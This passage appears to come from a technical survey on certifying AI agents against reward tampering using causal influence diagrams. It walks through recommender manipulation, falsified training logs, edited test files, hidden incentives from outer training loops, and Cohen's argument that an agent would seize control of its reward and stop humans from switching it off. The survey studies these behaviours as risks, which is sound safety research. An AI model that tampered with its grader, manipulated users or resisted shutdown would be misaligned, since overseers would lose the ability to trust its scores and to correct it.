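More varied data might include the missing kind of player, but such players could be very unusual. One might be an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves. Armstrong's earlier proposals avoid this problem by fixing the outcome of a random future event, which shares no information with anything the agent can affect now.

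Everitt agreed about the danger in the comments. He wrote that the absence of a control incentive on a variable does not protect it from side effects, especially if the variable is statistically dependent on the utility, and that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than side effects, since an agent could learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt acknowledged that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there.

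Everitt is right about the definition, because nothing in the counterfactual objective depends on the changed ranking, so the algorithm has no ICI on it. Armstrong's point matters more for safety, though. An agent that works fast damages the register only because the damage happens to accompany a better task score. But if players really buy the mace because their ranking changed, the manipulation itself produces the high spending in the data, and an algorithm that attributes the spending to skill favors the manipulation as strongly as before.

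The objection is weaker if the designers can calculate the objective instead of having the agent learn it. Using $S$ itself as the reward leaves nothing to predict, and so does grading a program with stored tests. In a simulator, designers can also create the missing combination and observe the result. Neither approach is possible for a recommender that has to learn from records of real users.

### What the counterfactual objective suppresses

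In the same discussion, Koen Holtman, who had designed similar agents, gave an example where the counterfactual objective works. A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking each cat post and only a 40 per cent chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post.

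Five cat posts bring an average of $0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$ clicks, and five panda posts bring $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas. One whose objective ignores the change of opinion values the panda posts at $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$ clicks, so it shows cats and forgoes the extra clicks it would get by changing the user's opinion.

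Holtman also pointed out that the arrow from the posts to the user's opinions is still in the diagram. If every available post changes opinions, the recommender will change them whichever post it chooses. Holtman therefore prefers to say the method "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it.

A recommender would also need an accurate model of each user's original opinions, before any recommendation influenced them. In practice, it has to combine clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate opinions held before a recommendation from those held after. Training on only one post per user would keep them separate but discard most of the data.

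For the matching game, Holtman suggested protecting the player's knowledge as well as the ranking. The algorithm would then predict spending as if neither had changed, which removes the proxy. But an opponent can affect spending in other ways, such as by stealing possessions that the player has to replace. Each extra protected variable leaves the algorithm less able to increase spending, and designers who protected enough variables could simply choose opponents at random.

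### Stability

A certificate does not imply that the reward channel is safe unless the channel is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

They draw a parallel with the difference between safety and security in computing. Some software makes users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, who can type the phrase too. A password would help against both. Removing an agent's incentive to tamper is most useful for systems that resist accidents but not attacks, because it removes the motive for an attack and the system itself already protects against accidents.

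The diagram cannot show whether a channel is stable. In the two-action example, the register is stable when the agent earns $S$, because working does not change it. Adding fast work makes the register unstable without adding or removing an arrow, since the decision could already affect both the task and the register. The certificate is equally valid before and after the change. An engineer who tested the agent before it discovered fast work would find the register intact in every run.

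One harmful example proves that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem. By definition, some sequence of actions can harm a manipulable state, and an agent with an unrelated goal might carry out that sequence. Therefore, no manipulable state is stable under every possible behaviour. Engineers can only gather evidence about the behaviour they expect, and their conclusion about stability will be a matter of degree.

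Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that engineers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function. It may also hold for systems that already withstand pressure from many directions, such as political preferences. It fails when good performance and harm tend to go together. For example, the content that most interests a user now might also radicalise them. A recommender that ignored any change in the user's views would still select that content. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave their study to future work. The earlier designs that a path-specific objective generalises, including current-RF optimisation and decoupled approval, also depend on stability, although their original descriptions did not acknowledge this.

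### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues show the effect of instability in a simulated recommender system, which they took from work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a neural network receives a sample of users and picks an article type for each. It earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The simulation then changes the users in two ways:

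- Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples.
- Users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they were shown.

The users' preferences are the delicate state. Their loyalty is part of the robust state, on the view that it is fair for a service to earn loyalty by being good.

The researchers train a population of recommenders for 2,000 steps. Each network learns by gradient descent to predict what users like, and every ten steps the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders that have made their users more loyal and more predictable, because those users click more. The path-specific objective changes the score that decides which recommenders survive, so that it no longer reflects changes in preferences. The researchers tried three estimates of the preferences users would otherwise have had:

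| Variant | Preferences used for scoring |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | The users' initial preferences |
| Policy baseline | Simulated preferences under random recommendations |
| State baseline | A rule by which each user's favourite type becomes slightly more preferred at every step |

Over 100 random seeds, all three variants left preferences closer to their starting point than ordinary training did. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

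Preferences still drifted under every variant, even when the recommendations were random, because users grow more interested in anything they see. The drift is faster when a user sees the same topic repeatedly, as tends to happen with an accurate recommender. An accurate recommender therefore changes preferences even without an incentive to do so.

An older remedy from Krueger and colleagues has a related problem. It moves the recommenders between separate groups of users at every step, so that no recommender benefits from the changes it causes. This slowed learning at first, and users' preferences drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

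The experiment is good evidence that removing an incentive can reduce influence without eliminating it. It gives little indication of how much influence would remain with real users, because the simulation's designers chose the rule by which users come to like what they see. The experiment also couldn't show whether users ended up better off, since nobody had specified which preferences would be desirable.

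### Impact incentives

Carey's concept of an impact incentive covers side effects as well as instrumental influence. It compares the value of a variable $W$ under an optimal policy with its value under a baseline policy $\pi'$. The analyst also chooses a distance function $\delta$, which measures how far apart two values are, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives

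$$\delta\big(W_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon),\; W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background factors. Unlike the ICI, this condition does not ask whether the change in $W$ affects the reward.

For the register, let the distance be 1 if the two states differ and 0 otherwise, and let the threshold be 0.5. The table shows how both concepts apply to the rule that gives a reward of $S$.

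| Available actions | Baseline | Register under optimal action | Register under baseline | ICI | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, tamper | Work | Honest | Honest | No | No |
| Work, tamper, fast work | Work | Overwritten | Honest | No | Yes |
| Work, tamper, fast work | Tamper | Overwritten | Overwritten | No | No |

The impact incentive detects the change that working fast causes in the register, but only with a suitable baseline. If the baseline already overwrites the register, the optimal agent has no further impact on it.

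The graphical criterion requires two paths, which may be separate:

$$D \dashrightarrow W \qquad\qquad D \dashrightarrow U$$

A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if the decision has directed paths to both $W$ and some utility node. If the decision has no path to $W$, then $W$ has the same value under every policy, so the distance is always zero. If it has no path to a utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero.

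To prove the converse, Carey constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every node on the two paths copies it. The optimal decision is 1, which makes $W$ equal to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 makes $W$ equal to 0.

Any useful agent has a path from its decision to its reward, so the impact test for a reward channel reduces to whether the agent's decision can affect the channel at all. A design can pass the instrumental control incentive (ICI) test by isolating the channel or by changing the objective, but only isolation passes the impact test. For example, a coding agent's design passes both if the agent cannot reach the stored tests. Current-RF optimisation and path-specific objectives pass the ICI test but fail the impact test, because the agent can still alter the channel.

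A certification that includes both tests can show which channels are safe from side effects and which depend on stability. If the decision cannot reach a part of the channel, it cannot have side effects there. If it can, the engineers need evidence about what the agent does in practice. Failing the impact test is a much weaker warning than failing the ICI test, since the original two-action design fails the impact test even though its optimal agent leaves the register alone.

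The impact test is also harder to evade by redrawing the diagram. If an engineer counts only the part of a system that selects actions as the agent, an ICI on the next state of the world can become a side effect. But the decision still has a path to that state and to the predicted reward, so the diagram admits an impact incentive wherever the engineer draws the agent's boundary. In the matching game, the player's ranking also fails the impact test, although the test does not distinguish between the algorithm changing the ranking by accident and changing it through a proxy.

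Engineers can look for impact by running the trained agent and the baseline separately and comparing how often each overwrites the register. This compares two probability distributions, so engineers do not need to know what both policies would have done in the same circumstances. However, it can miss some impact, because the two rates are equal if each policy overwrites the register in half of all runs but in different circumstances.

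### Penalising impact

Designers could also subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's reward:

$$\mathcal{U} - \lambda\,\delta(W, W')$$

Here $W'$ is the value of $W$ under the baseline and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-action example, with "work" as the baseline, fast work now scores $1.2 - \lambda$ and ordinary work still scores 1. Any $\lambda$ above 0.2 makes ordinary work optimal.

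The penalty brings back an ICI on the register, as Carey points out for impact penalties in general. If the agent worked but the register took the state it would have under fast work, the score would fall by $\lambda$. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the register at its baseline value, and the design fails the original test. The agent might also resist a legitimate correction that the user would not have made under the baseline, because the correction would count as impact.

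Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers want to prevent deliberate manipulation but can accept some drift. For example, users of a recommender may discover new interests, and the designers may welcome this as long as the system did not set out to cause it. A penalty is better when the designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to protect it from other influences too, such as content creators who try to draw users into political extremism. By the same reasoning, a penalty could suit a fixed set of tests that should never change during an episode, while a path-specific objective would better suit a reward function that users need to correct.

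## Checking the diagram against the real system

A certificate depends on the arrows that are absent from the diagram, so one overlooked arrow can void it. Suppose engineers grade an agent with a stored copy of the reward function, which the agent cannot open or edit. Every night, a maintenance program refits the stored copy to a log of the day's work. The agent writes that log, and its objective is the sum of today's and tomorrow's rewards.

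Today the agent can work or falsify the log. If it works, it gets a reward of 1 today, and the refitted function gives it 1 for tomorrow's work. If it falsifies the log, it gets 0 today, but the refitted function gives it 10 tomorrow. The engineers forgot about the refit, so their diagram has no log and no arrow into the reward function.

| Today's action | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Actual total | Total according to the engineers' diagram |
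|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Falsify the log | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The engineers' diagram passes the path test, and they expect the agent to work. But the real system contains the path

$$D \to L \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

where $L$ is the log, $\Theta_2$ is tomorrow's reward function and $R_2$ is tomorrow's reward. The optimal agent falsifies the log. If tomorrow's function were as it would have been after honest work, the total would fall from 10 to 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the function. The path theorem is still correct, but the engineers applied it to the wrong diagram.

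The exploit doesn't have to be reliable. If the refit accepts the false entries with probability $p$ and otherwise discards them, falsifying yields $10p + (1 - p) = 1 + 9p$ on average, which exceeds 2 whenever $p$ is above 1/9.

Once the engineers know about the refit, they can easily fix the problem. They can score both days with today's copy of the function, so that working earns 2 and falsifying earns 1. Or they can count only today's reward in the objective, so that working earns 1 and falsifying earns nothing.

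### Where diagrams go wrong

An engineer may draw variables that are too coarse. Farquhar and colleagues, whose path-specific objectives need a causal graph, acknowledge that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into nodes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives some rules for choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. "All tests intact" and "number of edited tests" break the last rule, because setting one restricts the other.

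If engineers grade a coding agent with a stored copy of its tests, a single diagram node for "the tests" might cover the test files but not a helper file that they import from the agent's folder. The agent could then change the test results by editing the helper, even though every test file matched the stored copy. With this error, the same program can pass the same tests in one run and fail them in another. Engineers can check for this by grading each program again in a fresh copy of the environment. They need to repeat this several times because some tests give random results anyway.

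Retraining can create a feedback loop. Suppose a coding agent's reward includes a score from a model that grades code quality, and developers retrain this model every week on recent submissions, including the agent's. Its grades then depend on the agent's earlier programs. To detect the loop, engineers can run a copy of the retraining system on two sets of submissions that differ only in what the agent wrote. If the two resulting graders score the same programs differently, the diagram needs an arrow from the agent's programs to the later grader.

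The causal structure can also change while the agent is running. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams struggle to express such changes. A coding agent might have no access to the grading machine on Monday but gain it on Thursday, when a user approves a new tool. An engineer who tested the arrow from the agent's actions to the grading machine on Monday would find no effect. The safe approach is to draw every arrow that could operate at any step and add a node for any permission that switches one on. Engineers should also repeat their tests whenever somebody changes the agent's tools or permissions.

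Building the diagram from separate models of each subsystem may help. Benthall and Lujan allow a model to have open inputs, which an engineer can later connect to another model's outputs. A model of the nightly refit would have an open input for its training data, which would prompt the engineer to ask where the data come from. But their method doesn't check the engineer's answer against the real system, and so far it covers only a single agent.

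Finally, a "frozen" grader may still be a file on a machine that the agent can reach. Engineers often call a grader frozen because no training program updates it, but the certificate requires that nothing the agent does can change the version that calculates its reward. If the coding agent's stored tests are in another folder on the same machine, an ordinary file command might overwrite them.

Engineers can test whether the agent is able to change the stored tests by placing a dummy file beside them, with the same permissions, and trying to change it from the agent's account. They should also submit a program that tries to change the file when the test harness runs it, since the harness may have permissions that the agent lacks. Before each grading run, they can check the stored tests against a saved checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. They need to keep the checksum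 on a different machine, because an agent that could rewrite both would escape detection.

All these checks are better at finding arrows than at ruling them out. One successful attempt to change the dummy file proves that an arrow exists, but a failed attempt rules out only the method the engineers tried.

### Incentives from an outer training loop

A diagram can describe the agent's own objective correctly and still omit another process that shapes the agent. Langlois and Everitt note that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the one that generates its data. This difference matters when developers train several agents and keep the best, because that selection is also a form of optimisation.

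Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such an outer loop can introduce an incentive that the inner objective lacks. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous actions:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |
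| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages $-0.5$. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that training had favoured actions for their effect on later rewards.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked the agents by their reward at the last step of each interval, so the outer loop, which selects agents, used the same reward as the inner loop, which trains them.

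The agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop but often did with it, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 0.5 at first. It then gets $-0.5$ at each step while the cooperators get 0, so selection tends to remove it.

Cooperation appeared even when the researchers replaced agents after every step, so a longer planning horizon cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that selection also relies on a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too and so has a higher reward.

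Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, the outer loop used a policy-gradient algorithm to maximise the total reward over an interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The other had no outer loop, and Q-learning estimated only the present reward of each action. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, because its estimates did not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the similar action before it. This happened only from a starting point chosen to favour cooperation.

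A prediction task gave similar results. The correct prediction for each of two random quantities was always 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added more than 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it made the other quantity less variable at the next step. Models learned the correct predictions under ordinary training, but under population-based training with large populations they often learned to make less accurate predictions that made the next step easier to predict.

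Krueger and colleagues could largely prevent both failures by moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step, a remedy they also tried on recommenders. But with only ten agents and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

The same paper introduced the recommender simulation in which Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the users more. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it changed users more than ordinary training did above 60 per cent accuracy and less below that level. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit their influence on users.

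These environments are small and artificial, so they show that an outer loop can add an incentive but not how often this happens in practice. The overnight log shows how an outer loop could affect a certificate. Suppose engineers train ten agents, each with its own log and reward function, and each agent's objective counts only today's reward, so falsifying the log earns it nothing. One agent happens to falsify its log anyway and scores 10 tomorrow, while the others score 1. If the engineers keep the agent with the highest score tomorrow, they select for falsification even though the diagram of each agent's objective passes the path test.

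Engineers should draw a second diagram for the outer loop, in which the decision is which agents to keep and the utility is the score used to choose them. For a coding agent, the outer loop would include choosing between saved versions of the model by their test results.

### Recovering a diagram from experiments

Kenton and colleagues offer a way to derive the whole diagram from experiments, including which nodes are decisions and utilities. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

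The diagram can include a second node for each variable's mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable depends on its parents. An experimenter can change a variable's value in a single run, or change its mechanism in every run so that an agent has time to adapt.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Let $D$ be its choice, $X$ its position and $U$ its utility. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

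$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials.

| Mechanism | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance if it chooses right | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
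| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |

The mouse's policy responds to both changes, but the mouse could want either the cheese or just to be on a particular side. To find out which, the experimenter can hand over the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in how often it slips, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese has no further effects to cut off, so it counts as the utility.

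The experimenter must also check that the mouse changes its policy because of the effects its choice has. If its choice no longer affects its position, the mouse should stop adapting its policy to where the cheese usually is. If it does stop, the choice is a decision node, and the recovered diagram is $D \to X \to U$.

The basic algorithm finds arrows by taking two variables, holding all the others fixed, and changing the first to see whether the second responds. It draws an arrow if the second responds under any setting of the other variables. Leaving an arrow out takes much more work, because the algorithm must check every setting and find no response. The coding agent's original diagram had six nodes. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 30 ordered pairs and 16 settings of the remaining nodes, or up to 480 comparisons. Adding six mechanisms with two values each would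 raise the maximum to 135,168. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient algorithms exist, though these usually need further assumptions.

They prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has a separate group of decisions and utilities, linked by paths from the decisions to the utilities.
- Agents adapt optimally to every change of mechanism.
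- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

A real training system will satisfy these assumptions only approximately. For example, a person and a robot that share the same utility violate the first assumption, and the algorithm treats them as one agent.

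The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, a qualification that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) add to their original summary in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*. In the overnight example, an experimenter who left out the log but measured tomorrow's reward function would still find that the agent's action changes the function, and would draw an arrow between them. If the experimenter left out both, they would find only an arrow from the action to tomorrow's reward, and the diagram would have no node on which the tampering incentive could appear.

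Testing whether a system is an agent can also take a lot of work, because the experimenter has to let the system adapt. A finished thermostat does not respond if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, most trained agents keep the same policy unless developers retrain them, so Kenton and colleagues usually count the training process as part of the agent. For a coding agent, each change of mechanism could require another training run. Checking whether the agent can overwrite its stored tests takes much less work, since it requires no retraining.

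The experiments can reveal influences that an ordinary causal influence diagram (CID) leaves out. For example, the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones has no path in its diagram from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if the designers trained the click model on ordinary records of user behaviour, a change in how users respond to posts would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would be adapting to its influence on users even though its diagram passes the path test.

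Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision's depends on another mechanism. They add that Everitt and colleagues probably had a different click model in mind, but the diagram alone does not distinguish the two models. The engineers' diagram would hide the overnight refit in the same way if they treated the reward function as a fixed rule for calculating the reward instead of giving it its own node.

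The experiments also help with actor-critic systems, where the result of the path test depends on what the engineer counts as the agent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned incentive analysis because one plausible diagram of such a system, with only the critic as an agent, shows no ICI on the state or the reward. In the experiments, the actor responds to a change in how actions affect the state only if the critic can relearn, because the actor follows the critic's updated predictions. The correct diagram therefore has two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply. Kenton and colleagues also accept the simpler one-agent diagram as accurate.

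### Building diagrams automatically

Language models can already draft influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws a CID of its own task using the PyCID library. The model reads a text version of the diagram before each action and can revise the diagram as it learns more. A program checks the diagram for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts.

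The method made the models more cautious. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 47 per cent of risky coding tasks with the method and 31 per cent with only a safety prompt. Revising the diagram mattered most when a risk emerged during the task. On risky phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80 per cent with revisions and 37 per cent without them.

These results measure the models' behaviour, not the diagrams' accuracy. The checking program would accept the engineers' diagram in the overnight example because the diagram has no cycles or disconnected parts. Hahm and colleagues also report that two of the four models they tested added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions hidden in their environment. An agent that drafts the diagram for its own certificate could be misled in the same way.

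A second language model can check the draft diagram. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) uses one model to propose causal links between variables and another to look for inconsistencies and missing common causes. This might remind an engineer of a forgotten log, but both models can miss the same problems, and neither can inspect the real system unless somebody gives it access.

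Other tools start from data. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) describes an agent that chooses and runs causal discovery algorithms on tables and time series, then interprets the results. But records of past runs may not be enough for certification, because two diagrams can fit every record and still differ on whether there is an incentive, as in the earlier example of a register that copies the agent's decision.

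*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues for a narrower role for language models. They should inspect data, find background information and explain each method's assumptions, but arrows and causal conclusions should come only from data, formal algorithms and expert judgement. This division of labour seems sensible for certification too. A language model could read a training system's code and list every program that writes to the grader's files, and engineers could then test each one. None of these four works intervenes on a reward channel to test for missing arrows.

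### Which arrows designers already know

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues answer the objection that nobody knows the true diagram by pointing out that many arrows follow from the designers' own choices. They add that every causal model requires knowledge of the causal structure.

The reply is strongest for arrows into the reward. Engineers who write the reward program can check in its code which files it opens and which days' rewards it adds up. This favours designs that change the objective over designs that isolate the channel. Engineers can verify in their own code that the reward program does not use the register, but to show that the agent cannot reach the register, they have to rule out every route through the operating system, the network and the people who maintain the machine.

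The assurance that the diagram matches the real system is weaker for arrows that depend on other people. Designers do not choose how users' opinions respond to a recommender's posts. They also cannot ensure, through their choice of objective, that a reward function stays private, which several of Everitt and colleagues' designs assume.

The person drawing the diagram may not know about even those arrows that people created deliberately. In the overnight example, one team may have written the grader and another the maintenance program. Each could describe its own part correctly, but nobody would see the path from the log to tomorrow's reward until someone combined the two descriptions.

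## Whether a trained agent follows the certified objective

A certificate applies to the objective used in training, but training can produce an agent that does not pursue that objective. In the two-action example, the designers can remove the incentive to tamper by setting the reward equal to $S$, whatever the state of the register. A trained agent might still overwrite the register because it has not learned which action earns more reward, wrongly believes that overwriting gives a reward of 10, or has acquired a goal unrelated to its reward.

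The theorems do not exclude any of these possibilities, because they compare rewards within the designers' diagram. Everitt and colleagues limit their claims to outer alignment. Inner alignment is the separate problem of whether a learned system with goals of its own shares the training objective.

### Agents that are not optimal

A certificate only partly covers suboptimal agents. The proof that a missing path rules out an incentive applies to every policy, so even an agent that plans badly cannot gain reward through the channel. But it can still tamper by mistake. An agent that explores at random will sometimes overwrite the register, and one that misjudges what caused its reward can learn to do so regularly, as the uncorrected Q-learning agents did under decoupled approval.

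When a design fails the test, a weak agent may be unable to exploit the flaw. Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram shows actual ways of getting reward, which matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. They leave open how capable a system must be. It might need to reason explicitly about causes to find an exploit, or it might find one by accident and repeat it without understanding it.

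Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent learns while it acts in the environment that produces its rewards. Many developers instead collect data first and train the agent on it afterwards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to hold in that case too, but leave the details to later work.

### What the agent takes to be the source of its reward

A capable agent may learn a model of the world that differs from the designers' diagram. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent can rarely tell from its experience whether its reward depends on the state of the world or on the signal that reports that state. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

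In one thought experiment, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number from the camera image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a "distal" model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a "proximal" model, in which it is the number in the camera image. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly.

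The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose useful work keeps the box at 0.5, and the box falls to 0 whenever the agent stops working.

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Reward under the distal model | Reward under the proximal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent holds up the paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

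The reward depends on what the camera records, so the test refutes the distal model. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the paper in place.

Whether the test is worth trying depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal model is and how much time it has left. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the proximal model and $T$ the number of steps left, including the test. Working throughout earns $0.5T$. If the agent tries the paper for one step, keeps it up if it pays and otherwise goes back to work, it expects

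$$qT + (1-q)\cdot 0.5\,(T-1)$$

This exceeds $0.5T$ whenever $q > 1/(T+1)$. With 999 steps left, the test is justified if $q$ is above 1 in 1,000, but with one step left, $q$ must be above one half.

The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises the value of finding out which hypothesis is true.
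3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Its available actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the paper. Assumptions 5 and 6 lead to Cohen's more extreme conclusion, that the agent would take over the world to stop anyone from ever interrupting its reward.

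Cohen acknowledges that the assumptions can fail. A chess program would probably never consider the proximal model, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards has little to gain from experiments. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result any plausible model predicts, which discourages it from trying anything radically new.

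In the interview, one of the hosts suggests holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that this message also has to reach the agent through some physical device, such as a button. A proximal model could then treat the reward as whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. The other host suggests that the agent might find it easier to alter its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch the agent off, so an agent that cared about the distant future would still have to stop them.

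If the designers' diagram leaves out the camera and has an arrow straight from the box to the reward, the certificate is void because the diagram is wrong, and the agent may discover the mistake before the designers do. The argument also matters when the diagram is right. Suppose engineers grade a coding agent with stored tests it cannot reach, and the agent's folder contains copies of those tests. In ordinary training, a program that passes the stored tests also passes the copies, so the agent's experience is consistent with its reward coming from the copies. An agent that gives this hypothesis a small probability, and has many tasks ahead, has reason to edit the copies once to see what happens.

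When the agent tampers with the test files, its reward does not rise, and it goes back to writing programs. A correct certificate therefore rules out any lasting gain from tampering, but an agent that is unsure how its reward works may still try it. Tampering with test files does little harm, so engineers could let the agent try it during training, but other kinds of tampering might do permanent damage.

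### Learned causal and world models

A capable agent's model of the world may nevertheless be roughly right. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it continues to perform well after many different distribution shifts, which are changes in the processes that generate its data. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model.

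The idea behind such results is that an agent's choices reveal what it expects. In the overnight refit example, falsifying the log earned $1 + 9p$ on average, where $p$ was the probability that the refit accepted the false entries. Suppose an agent maximises its total reward, and engineers gradually raise the total for honest work. If the agent switches from falsifying the log to honest work when that total reaches 2.35, it behaves as if $p = 0.15$, because $1 + 9 \times 0.15 = 2.35$. From enough such choices, the engineers could reconstruct much of what the agent has learned.

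Richens and Everitt's theorem covers tasks in which the decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility, such as predicting the weather. It does not cover tampering, because the agent's decision then affects the reward through the channel.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that act over many steps in an environment whose whole state they can observe. Each agent receives various goals, such as steering the environment into a particular state. If an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of these goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of how the environment responds to its actions.

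According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), if an agent can achieve all goals of depth $n$, the error in the model recovered from it is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where depth measures how far ahead the agent has to plan. Halving this bound takes goals four times as deep. The paper also extends the theorem to environments that the agent cannot fully observe, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

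For certification, these theorems are mainly a reason not to assume that an agent hasn't learned how its reward can be tampered with. If the environment includes a way to change the reward channel, an agent that is good at many tasks there has probably learned a model that includes it, even if the engineers left the arrow out of their diagram. In principle, engineers could also extract the agent's model and compare it with their diagram.

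The theorems do not show that the agent's model matches the diagram closely enough to predict its behaviour. If the true value of $p$ is 0.15 and honest work yields a reward of 2, falsifying the log is the better choice. An agent that estimates $p$ at 0.1 expects only 1.9 from falsifying, so it does the honest work. A model of how states follow actions also does not determine the nested counterfactuals in the definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI).

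The theorems also don't identify the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* starts from a known goal and a known policy and derives the world model. Other methods start from a known policy and world model and infer the goal. An engineer who watches a trained agent leave the log alone may know neither its goal nor its world model. The agent might want reward and underestimate $p$, or it might know that falsifying the log would increase its reward and not care about reward.

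### Reward and the goals that training produces

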